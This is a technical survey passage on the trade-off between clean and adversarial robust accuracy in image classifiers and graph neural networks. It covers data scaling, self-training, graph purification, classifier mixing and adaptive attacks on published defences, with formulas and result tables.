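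Both patterns can occur in one theory. Raghunathan and colleagues cite Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), who found that with a weak attacker, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero as examples are added. With an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with infinite data. The results of the two experiments may therefore come from different parts of similar curves, or from curves for different attacker strengths.

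Neither experiment used more data than the original training sets, so neither shows how large the gap would be with more. A gap measured in percentage points also tends to shrink simply because both networks make fewer errors. When both networks were trained on all 50,000 images, the one trained adversarially at 2/255 still made 36% more errors than the ordinary one.

### When adversarial training lowers even robust accuracy

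With very few training examples, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks that visibly remove information about an image's class without changing the class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker covers a two-by-two-pixel square. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographed backgrounds, the attacker blurs the bird or changes its brightness.

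For the brightness attack, adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than standard training with fewer than about 200 training images, and higher robust accuracy with more. The same reversal occurred with the CIFAR-10 masks. With 20 Waterbirds images, adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its prediction under attack, but the network made so many more mistakes on unaltered images that its robust accuracy fell. Early stopping did not prevent this.

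Their linear model explains the failure. For example, the training set could have 50 examples with 1,000 features each. The first feature is 6 or −6, depending on the label, and the other 999 are random noise with standard deviation 1. An attacker can move the first feature by up to 4, which is too little to change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is perfectly accurate and robust.

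With fewer examples than features, however, a learner can also separate the training set using the noise alone, with a margin of about $\sqrt{999/50}\approx4.5$. The maximum-margin classifier weights the two sources in proportion to their margins:

- **Standard training** sees a signal of 6 and noise worth 4.5, so it relies mostly on the signal. Its robust error is about 0.4%.
- **Adversarial training** sees the signal after the attack has reduced it to 2, so it relies mostly on the noise. Its robust error is about 19%.

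Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this setting robust error rises steadily with the training budget. The result depends on the attack targeting the true signal. The usual small changes to every pixel are spread over many directions, and the paper does not show the same increase in robust error for them.

### Robust self-training

Labelled photographs are expensive, but unlabelled ones are not. Robust self-training uses them as follows:

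1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Let this network label a large set of unlabelled images. Some of these labels will be wrong.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss that combines errors on the unaltered images and errors on attacked versions of them.

The ordinary network supplies the labels because it has higher clean accuracy. The new network has to resist attacks while staying close to the ordinary network's answers on typical images.

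Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. Their earlier illustration, with true weights $(1,0,2)$, shows how. Standard training found $(0,0,2)$, and adding one correct training example raised the clean error from 1 to 2.5 because the square of the second coordinate averages 9 across test inputs, while the square of the first averages 1.

Unlabelled inputs reveal these averages. Robust self-training still fits both examples, so its first two weights must add up to 1, but among the solutions that do, it picks the one whose predictions differ least from those of standard training on typical inputs:

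$$\min_{\theta_1+\theta_2=1}\ \theta_1^2+9\,\theta_2^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_1=0.9,\ \theta_2=0.1.$$

The clean error falls to $0.1^2+9\times0.1^2=0.1$, a tenth of the error after standard training. In general, the theorem guarantees that the clean error is no higher than after standard training and that the robust error equals the clean error. The theorem assumes enough unlabelled data to know the input distribution exactly.

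For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. All the networks below are WideResNet-28-10s, and the attack is PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
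| Consistency under attack, no assigned labels | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With adversarial training, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The labels assigned to these images seem to matter for clean accuracy, because a method that used the images only to train the network to make the same prediction before and after an attack had lower clean accuracy than TRADES had without them.

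The table also allows a fairly close comparison of ordinary and robust networks at two amounts of data. Without the unlabelled images, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, the drop is 4.6 points compared with standard self-training on the same images. For TRADES, the drop shrinks from 11.2 to 6.7 points. This supports the finite-sample explanation, but more than half of the loss remains after an elevenfold increase in images, most of which had labels from a network that is sometimes wrong.

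The loss of clean accuracy can seem to disappear at smaller perturbation budgets. With a smaller network and a budget of 2/255, robust self-training reached 95.15% clean accuracy, compared with 94.63% for standard training. But the standard network was trained without unlabelled images, which raised standard training's accuracy by 1.2 points in the table above. If both methods had used those images, standard training might still have been slightly more accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would eliminate the trade-off.

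### How many examples robustness needs

Theoretical results differ on how much data would be enough. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two normally distributed classes for which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that square root is about 55. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that the number of examples needed can also grow exponentially.

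Their construction resembles the grid that Li and colleagues used to show that a robust network may need an enormous number of parameters, but it concerns the number of training examples instead. All features except the last are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature reveals the label but is tiny, so an attacker can erase it. For 50,000 training examples, they choose 22 random features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these and gives no information about the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, while a classifier that uses the last feature has 100% clean accuracy.

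Real labels follow patterns that make them far easier to learn, so the theorem describes a worst case. Prach and Lampert trained networks on CIFAR-10 whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which makes robustness easy to certify. They kept total computation constant by training for more epochs on smaller sets. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 36/255 (about 0.14). Training longer on a fixed set helped much less, and the gains leveled off.

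They also looked for real counterparts of the tiny last feature. Principal component analysis splits images into independent patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Of CIFAR-10's 3,072 patterns, all but the first 512 together account for about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network that saw only those reached 85% clean accuracy. Networks that saw only the first 512 did almost as well as with the full images:

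| Patterns kept | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | Lipschitz network, certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 43% | 31% |
| First 512 | 91% | 61% |
| All 3,072 | 94% | 62% |

In this experiment, the faint patterns add about three points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. If nothing else in the image can replace them, a robust network would lose those three points no matter how much data it was trained on. But with more examples, networks might well learn the same distinctions from the stronger patterns, and the experiment can't rule that out.

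The trade-off remains large with ordinary amounts of data. In one of their networks, changing only the loss function lowered clean accuracy from 93.2% to 76.8% and raised certified robust accuracy from 0% to 61.7%. Lipschitz networks also had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, but they failed on new images.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Larger experiments have tried to predict how far adversarial training can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with

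$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,q^{c}}{D^{b}}+E\,q^{e},\qquad q=1+\text{FID}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces the third, which is smaller when the images have a lower FID.

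The formula predicted the loss for two image generators that were not used to fit it. According to the formula, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues followed such recommendations to train the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, using 500 million generated images.

Even with unlimited perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is also the study's estimate of human performance. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The study's largest training run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. Two versions of the formula gave similar limits, but both describe WideResNets trained with one method. A better architecture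 or training method could follow a different curve.

#### What happens to clean accuracy

A limit on robust accuracy does not show whether the trade-off would remain. The loss in the formula is the TRADES loss with $\beta=5$, so its floor does not separately limit clean accuracy. If robust accuracy levelled off at 90%, clean accuracy could end anywhere from 90% to 100%.

A WideResNet-82-8, trained with about as much computation as the previous record holder, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. The largest run raised clean accuracy by another 0.57 points and robust accuracy by 2.12. Both were still rising with scale, but clean accuracy rose slowly, and the best network still misclassified 6.3% of unaltered photographs. Without an ordinary network trained on the same generated images, we can't tell how much of that error comes from robust training.

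#### Attacked photographs that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the floor came partly from the attacks. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the altered versions of these images, and the three people also classified the originals.

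On average, the people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. If they had classified all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure. The researchers also counted invalid images directly, calling an image invalid unless at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, chose the original label. This gave a lower figure of 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

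With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Changed labels therefore explain some of the network's errors, but most remain. The changes to the images were within the usual limit of 8/255, and earlier evidence that changes of this size alter the labels of photographs was weak.

The study's three human labellers were the researchers themselves, and they misread some of the original images, so the attacks did not cause every error. The attacks targeted one very robust network. Attacks on such networks tend to produce images that people see as another class, so the share of these invalid images would probably be lower for a less robust network. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training create invalid images too. If so, adversarial training teaches the network some wrong labels, and a larger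 training set would contain more of them.

### Ordinary training on billions of images

Perhaps ordinary training on enough images would produce robustness without any special method. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks need no access to the network and are often plainly visible. They include geometric masks, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects. The average share of correctly classified images that these attacks broke followed

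$$\text{success rate in \%}\approx55.5-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images}).$$

This rate falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, much larger than the drop for a tenfold increase in data. Models with more training data also tended to be larger, so these two simple fits do not separate the effects of data and size. The model with the lowest rate, DINOv2-G at 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected set of images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not match it.

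These success rates are weak evidence of robustness to small pixel changes under AutoAttack, because the attacks are so different. They also leave out images that a model misclassifies without an attack, so they do not measure clean accuracy. Still, Zimmerli and colleagues show that the number of training images is a poor guide to robustness unless image quality and model size are also known.

### Matched pairs on growing training sets

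To find out whether the gap closes, researchers would have to train ordinary and robust networks in pairs. Both networks in a pair would have the same architecture and see the same images with the same labels, and each would get the training settings that suit it best. The training sets should range from a few thousand images to hundreds of millions, so that the results can show whether the gap grows before it shrinks. For each method, the clean error could then be fitted with

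$$\text{clean error}(D)=E+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

If $E$ is the same for both methods, the trade-off comes from limited data. If it is higher for adversarial training, part of the loss is permanent for that method and architecture. The networks need to grow with the data, because a fixed network size could itself create a permanent gap. Matching the two methods by images seen could give a different answer from matching them by total computation, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

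The test images should be new photographs, because generated training images can resemble the existing test set too closely. Repeating the experiment at several budgets would help identify the cause of any remaining gap. If the gap closed at 2/255 but persisted at 8/255, that would be consistent with attacks changing the correct label, though stronger attacks also erase more of the useful patterns. If the gap persisted at 2/255, where attacks are very unlikely to change the label, that would be evidence that photographs contain useful patterns too faint for any robust network to use.

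## Defences that try to keep both accuracies

Adversarial training uses a single network to classify both clean and attacked inputs. Some newer defences split this task between two networks, and others change which inputs are attacked during training or how strongly. Several reportedly make networks much more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy, especially on citation graphs. Those results depend on whether training included the papers used for testing, and on whether the attack was designed to account for the defence.

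### Adversarial training for graph networks

A network that has stored the clean graph can appear perfectly robust in a transductive test. Gosch and colleagues unintentionally produced such a network on Cora in their study of adversarial training. They began with self-training, using an ordinary network's predictions on the clean graph as provisional labels for the unlabelled papers, including the test papers. They then trained a second network, a GPRGNN, against an attacker who could change as many links as the graph contains. The GPRGNN classified 82.0% of the test papers correctly on the clean graph and 81.7% after PGD had changed that many links.

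The GPRGNN had memorized which provisional label goes with each keyword list and did not use the links. When Gosch and colleagues kept the test papers out of training, a GPRGNN adversarially trained with a smaller budget reached 79.9% clean accuracy and 66.3% accuracy under a much weaker attack.

The GPRGNN (generalized PageRank GNN) differs from a GCN in that it learns how far to look along the links. It computes

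$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\Big),$$

where $\hat A$ is the same averaging matrix as in the GCN and $H$ contains class scores that a small network computes from each paper's keywords alone. The learned number $\gamma_k$ sets the weight of the scores after $k$ rounds of averaging. A GCN layer corresponds to a fixed choice, with all the weight on one round.

In the example of the reinforcement-learning paper that is given a false citation to a paper on genetic algorithms, both papers have weight 0.2 after one round of averaging. If training has set $\gamma_0=0.6$ and $\gamma_1=0.4$, the paper's own scores have weight $0.6+0.4\times0.2=0.68$ and the false neighbour's scores have weight $0.4\times0.2=0.08$. Adversarial training can move weight towards the paper's own scores by changing the $\gamma$ values, whereas in a GCN it can adjust only the weights applied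 to the features.

The next table shows results on CiteSeer in the inductive setting, where the test papers are absent from training. The attack, LRBCD, uses gradients to search random blocks of possible links. For each paper, it may change at most half as many links as the paper has. Its total number of changes is limited to 25% of half the sum of the test papers' link counts. Both forms of training use provisional labels.

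| Network | Self-training: clean | Self-training: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.1% | 54.5% | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| APPNP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| GAT | 72.2% | 38.6% | 72.8% | 53.7% |
| ChebNetII | 72.2% | 57.3% | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| GPRGNN | 73.7% | 63.7% | 73.7% | 70.1% |

ChebNetII, which also learns its filter, gained 4.4 points of robust accuracy from adversarial training. The GPRGNN gained 6.4 points, but the GCN gained only 1.7. The GAT started very low and gained the most, but still ended below the GCN. The GPRGNN already had much of its lead over the GCN after self-training, so adversarial training explains only part of that lead.

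Without the limit on changes per paper, the GPRGNN's learned weights came to resemble those for a graph whose links carry no information. On a small social network, the GPRGNN learned to ignore the links almost completely. A neural network that does this resists false links well, but some of that resistance is probably over-robustness.

### Repairing the graph before classifying it

Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, leave the classifier alone and train a second network, GPR-GAE, to repair the graph. The classifier learns from the clean training graph in the usual way. GPR-GAE never sees a label. In each round of its training, it practises on a randomly damaged copy of the graph:

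1. Add random false links, one and a half times as many as the graph has real ones.
2. Remove 20% of the real links and 20% of the false ones.
3. Give each remaining link a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.
4. Have GPR-GAE score every real and every false link between 0 and 1, and adjust its weights so that real links score higher and false ones lower.

To score a link, GPR-GAE applies eight learned filters to each of the two papers it connects. The first uses only the paper's own keywords, and the others reach from one to seven links away. Ordinary averaging makes two falsely linked papers look alike, which hides the false link. A learned filter can instead give a negative weight to direct neighbours and a positive weight to papers two links away. Differences in their wider surroundings may then still distinguish the reinforcement-learning paper from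 its false neighbour.

At test time, GPR-GAE scores the links of the possibly altered graph and replaces their weights with the scores. It repeats this on the reweighted graph until the weights change by less than a thousandth, up to a limit of five rounds. The classifier then takes the final weighted graph as input. The stated amount of computation grows with the number of links in the graph, which implies that GPR-GAE scores only links that are present, so it can weaken a false citation but not restore a deleted one.

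Lee and Park tested this in the inductive setting on Cora and gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks. The attack, PRBCD, is LRBCD without the limit per paper. At a budget of 25%, it can change roughly 130 links, about one for every two test papers. The table gives averages with their reported spread.

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust, 25% | Robust, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Standard | 79.4 ± 0.7% | 46.9 ± 1.5% | 29.3% |
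| GCN | Self-training | 82.5 ± 0.9% | 52.7 ± 1.2% | 37.2% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 80.3 ± 1.7% | 51.7 ± 2.4% | 34.6% |
| GCN | Standard, with repair | 79.4 ± 0.3% | 69.7 ± 2.9% | 61.3% |
| GCN | Self-training, with repair | 81.6 ± 0.7% | 69.0 ± 1.2% | 60.8% |
| GPRGNN | Standard | 81.4 ± 1.2% | 49.4 ± 1.9% | 33.1% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training | 81.1 ± 1.8% | 51.8 ± 1.3% | 36.8% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 79.5 ± 2.0% | 61.1 ± 4.4% | 48.5% |
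| GPRGNN | Standard, with repair | 81.6 ± 1.1% | 70.6 ± 2.3% | 64.2% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training, with repair | 80.7 ± 1.6% | 70.2 ± 1.6% | 61.6% |

For GPRGNN, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points over self-training, and repair raised it by 18.8 points. Repair also gave large gains with APPNP and GAT.

The differences in clean accuracy are much less certain. Lee and Park describe the 1.6 percentage points that the GPRGNN lost to adversarial training as a sacrifice, but the loss amounts to roughly four of about 270 test papers, and the reported spread is as large as the loss. The same caution applies to the claim that repair preserves clean accuracy. On OGB-arXiv, a graph of 169,343 papers where chance matters less, repair lowered the GCN's clean accuracy from 70.8% to 69.1%.

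For the GCN, adversarial training did not beat self-training on either measure. In Gosch and colleagues' own Cora experiment with the same attack, it gained half a point on both. Both results show that adversarial training does very little for a GCN once it has provisional labels to learn from.

#### How strong the attack on the repaired graph was

An attack on the repaired graph has to compute gradients through every round of repair, which takes a lot of memory. Lee and Park searched Cora's roughly 3.7 million possible links in blocks of 10,000, and they report that PGD, which considers all links at once, is impractical against GPR-GAE even on CiteSeer. To find a strong attack, they compared eight loss functions and three block sizes and used the most damaging loss. Still, 70.6% is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and this limit may be looser than the one for an ordinary GPRGNN.

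Lee and Park also give a theorem that the repair rounds converge to a single stable graph if GPR-GAE always maps two graphs to outputs that are closer together than the inputs. As evidence that GPR-GAE meets this condition, they report that the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.40 across 100 pairs of damaged versions of the Cora test graph. At that ratio, five rounds would shrink the distance to the stable graph to about 1% of its initial value.

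However, a stable graph can differ from the clean one. If the two were the same, accuracy under attack would be almost equal to clean accuracy, but for the GPRGNN it is 11 points lower. The 100 pairs also contained only random false links, so a deliberate attacker may find pairs with a larger ratio.

### Whether splitting the loss reveals a conflict

Lee and Park argue that adversarial training contains an inherent conflict, and they support this with a formula. Call a paper affected if the attacker has changed something within the network's reach, which for a two-layer GCN means up to two links away. With $\lambda$ as the share of unaffected papers, they write the adversarial loss as

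$$\lambda\cdot\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_{\text{unaffected}}\ \ell\big(f(G)_v,y_v\big)}_{\text{accuracy term}}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\underbrace{\max_{G'}\ \operatorname{avg}_{\text{affected}}\ \ell\big(f(G')_v,y_v\big)}_{\text{robustness term}}.$$

The proof only sorts the papers into two groups and adds up their losses separately. If an attack reaches 40 of 100 papers, the total is 0.6 times the average loss of the other 60 plus 0.4 times the average loss of the 40. This holds for every network, including one that classifies all papers correctly from their keywords and has almost no loss in either group. The two terms conflict only if lowering one raises the other, and the formula does not imply that. (Strictly, $\lambda$ also depends on which links the attacker changes, so it does not belong outside the maximum.) TRADES comes from a similar split of robust error into natural and boundary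 error, which does not imply a conflict either.

Their second argument is better and does not need the formula. A strong attack during training can change a paper's surroundings so much that its original label no longer fits. The network then learns a false association, which may harm its predictions on the clean graph. Most researchers therefore train with small attack budgets, which leaves the network vulnerable to larger attacks. This conflict comes from the budget, though, and would disappear if the attack made only changes that preserve the correct label.

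The two tasks can still interfere after they are separated, because a repair network that removes unusual but genuine citations lowers clean accuracy whatever the classifier has learned. In Lee and Park's tests on CiteSeer, a GCN had 71.5% clean accuracy. Two older repair methods reduced this, SVD-GCN to 66.7% by simplifying the graph and GOOD-AT to 68.1% by removing links it classified as suspicious. GPR-GAE interfered much less, with a clean accuracy of 71.2%.

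### Attacks adapted to graph defences

Many graph defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Mujkanovic and colleagues selected seven of 49 published defences before running any experiments. Under attacks adapted to these defences, several did worse than an undefended GCN.

A common kind of defence finds a property that distinguishes the false links of one attack and removes links with that property. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between papers whose keywords overlap too little. It measures similarity as the number of shared keywords divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two papers together. Suppose our reinforcement-learning paper and a paper on genetic algorithms have 18 keywords each and share one. Their similarity is $1/35\approx0.029$, well above the threshold of 0.01 that Lee and Park used for this defence. An attacker who knows the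 rule can therefore evade it by choosing false neighbours that share a keyword.

SVD-GCN takes more work to break. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns, because the false links of an earlier attack, Nettack, mostly appear in the weak ones. Standard attacks waste their budget on links that the approximation removes, and its gradients are too unstable to guide a search. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how well each possible link fits the strong patterns, and multiplied each change by that estimate during the search:

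$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\ \approx\ \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\odot \mathrm{Weight}(A).$$

LRA is the approximation, $\delta A$ the attacker's changes and $\odot$ entry-by-entry multiplication. The right-hand side has usable gradients, which lead the search towards false links that will survive. They then tested the altered graphs on the complete, unmodified defence. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. By contrast, SVD-GCN still reached 59.8% in Lee and Park's comparison on CiteSeer, which used changes computed against an undefended GCN.

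Other defences have weaknesses that are hidden by accident. ProGNN, for example, learns a cleaned graph and the classifier's weights together. At first, attacks on its training data worked only if the defender used the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by computing each attack step against one of several networks trained with different seeds. They also left out a part of ProGNN's loss that takes a lot of computation while searching for attacks, and put it back for the final test.

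Some newer defences are still published without tests against attacks adapted to them. In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy than a GCN on Cora both without an attack (85.6% against 83.3%) and after the Min-Max attack at a rate of 25% (77.7% against 73.9%). Their network splits each Cora paper's features into several groups and filters out neighbours whose similarity is unusual. An attacker who knows this type of rule can plan around it. They test the network against Min-Max, Nettack and random changes, but do not describe any of these as adapted to the filter. The robust accuracy could be far lower under an adapted attack, though this would not affect the gain in clean accuracy.

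### Mixing an ordinary and a robust image classifier

An image has no links to repair, but two networks can still share the work. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an ordinary classifier $g$ with an adversarially trained one $h$, and neither needs further training. The combined score for class $i$ is

$$f_i(x)=\log\big((1-\alpha)\,\sigma(g(x))_i+\alpha\,\sigma(h(x))_i\big),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1,$$

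where $\sigma$ is the softmax function.

The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks are often extremely confident in the wrong answer when attacked. Bai and colleagues therefore discard the ordinary network's confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1. If the two networks disagree, the robust network's class wins exactly when

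$$p_{\text{own class}}-p_{\text{other class}}>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where both probabilities come from the robust network. With $\alpha=0.6$ the threshold is about 0.67.

Suppose an unaltered photograph shows a dog, and the robust network wrongly gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 40%. The difference of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.67, so the defence uses the ordinary network's correct answer, "dog". Suppose instead that an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the ordinary network gives "dog" 100%. If the robust network still gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the difference is 0.85 and the answer remains "cat". The attacker succeeds if the robust network's lead for "cat" falls below 0.67, even if that network alone would still have answered correctly. Some loss of robust accuracy is therefore hard to avoid.

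To reduce this loss, Bai and colleagues pass the robust network's scores through a nonlinear function that widens the gap in confidence between its more and less confident predictions. For example, with two classes, squaring leaves scores of 1 and 0 unchanged, with a probability difference of 0.46, but turns scores of 3 and 0 into 9 and 0, which raises the difference from 0.91 to almost 1. Multiplying all scores by a constant would make the uncertain prediction more confident too. An algorithm chooses the function's three parameters to give the highest clean accuracy at a required level of robust accuracy. To limit computation, it assumes that the ordinary network is right on every unaltered image that the robust network classifies correctly.

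On CIFAR-100, the robust network alone had 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy, while the mixture had 83.08% and 41.80%. Mixtures reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack and with attacks strengthened for the mixture. One change to the attacks worked around the gradients lost by fixing the ordinary network's confidence. These tests make the robust accuracies more credible than those of most graph defences.

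### Weaker attacks on borderline images

*Robust Alignment* (April 2026) keeps a single network and changes adversarial training. Wang and colleagues first experimented on training images close to the decision boundary. They counted an image as borderline if the network classified it correctly but an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could change the prediction. Weakening the attack on these images to 0.8/255 during training, or removing it, hardly affected the trained network's robust accuracy, and a suitable weak attack improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust.

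Their training method, RAAT, therefore attacks borderline images only weakly. It also adds a second term to the loss:

1. Make two versions of a training image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, with ordinary data augmentation such as cropping or flipping.
2. Attack each version separately to get $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$.
3. Blend the two attacked versions into $\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'$.
4. Penalize the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions, $\lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)$.

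Wang and colleagues want the network's internal response to change gradually with the image as long as the label stays the same. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give the same fully confident answer for every altered version of an image, and they believe this makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated.

The table compares RAAT with older methods, using averages of three runs and AutoAttack at the usual budget.

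| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: clean / robust | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 58.53% / 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% | 58.53% / 25.65% |

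Cons-AT also uses two versions of each image, but trains the network to make the same prediction for both attacked versions. RAAT improves on ordinary adversarial training in every column, by up to 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, it beats Cons-AT by at most 0.3 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs, so RAAT's new ideas may add little to a method that already compares two versions.

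In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Wang, Ding and Wang limit how much of the network changes, rather than limiting the attack. They start from vision transformers trained on ImageNet and adversarially train only the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-B trained this way was more robust than one with all its parameters adversarially trained. Its accuracy was also higher than with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, by 3.0 points on clean images and 2.8 points under PGD.

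They call the selected parameters critical for robustness and report control experiments to show that these parameters are not just important in general. But setting them to zero in a fully trained network lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8% and robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, so both accuracies evidently depend on the same parameters.

### Better trade-offs and different compromises

A change that raises one accuracy and lowers the other may still be an improvement if the trade-off is much better than usual. In TRADES, for instance, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 1 reduces robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by slightly more than it raises clean accuracy. MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy, a trade-off that no familiar setting of a single training method offers. The mixture therefore has a better trade-off curve, and adjusting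 $\alpha$ afterwards only moves it along that curve.

Part of this gain comes from adding a second, more accurate network, which may also have learned from more data. The CIFAR-100 vision transformer described earlier achieves nearly the same clean accuracy (82.45%) and higher robust accuracy (44.07%) using only one network at test time.

On Cora, graph repair gives 2.1 points more clean accuracy and 9.5 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training of the GPRGNN. Only the gain in robust accuracy is clearly larger than the spread. This is the largest improvement among the graph defences here that were tested against an adapted attack, and a stronger attack would shrink it. On CiteSeer, adversarial training of the GPRGNN also raised robust accuracy with no measured loss of clean accuracy. GCORN, which restricts the weight matrices of a GCN, had a similar result, but it was not tested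 against an attack designed for it.

For RAAT, the answer depends on the comparison. It improves both accuracies over ordinary adversarial training, but against several newer methods it is a different compromise. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL (2021) | 60.74% | 22.44% | 41.59% |
| HAT (2022) | 59.19% | 23.75% | 41.47% |
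| RAAT (2026) | 58.53% | 25.65% | 42.09% |
| ADR (2024) | 56.54% | 26.42% | 41.48% |
| TE (2022) | 56.45% | 26.30% | 41.38% |

Methods in the table with lower clean accuracy mostly have higher robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues rank the methods by the mean of the two accuracies, which puts RAAT first by half a point. The mean is a poor measure of a trade-off because a model can score well without being robust. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 80.75% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy would score 40.4%, more than four of the nine methods in their full comparison, although it is a larger network.

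A stronger version of RAAT, built on a method that averages weights during training, does better. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, beating the two most robust earlier methods in the comparison on both measures. Its clean accuracy is still about ten points below the 93.02% of an ordinary ResNet-18, a closely related network.
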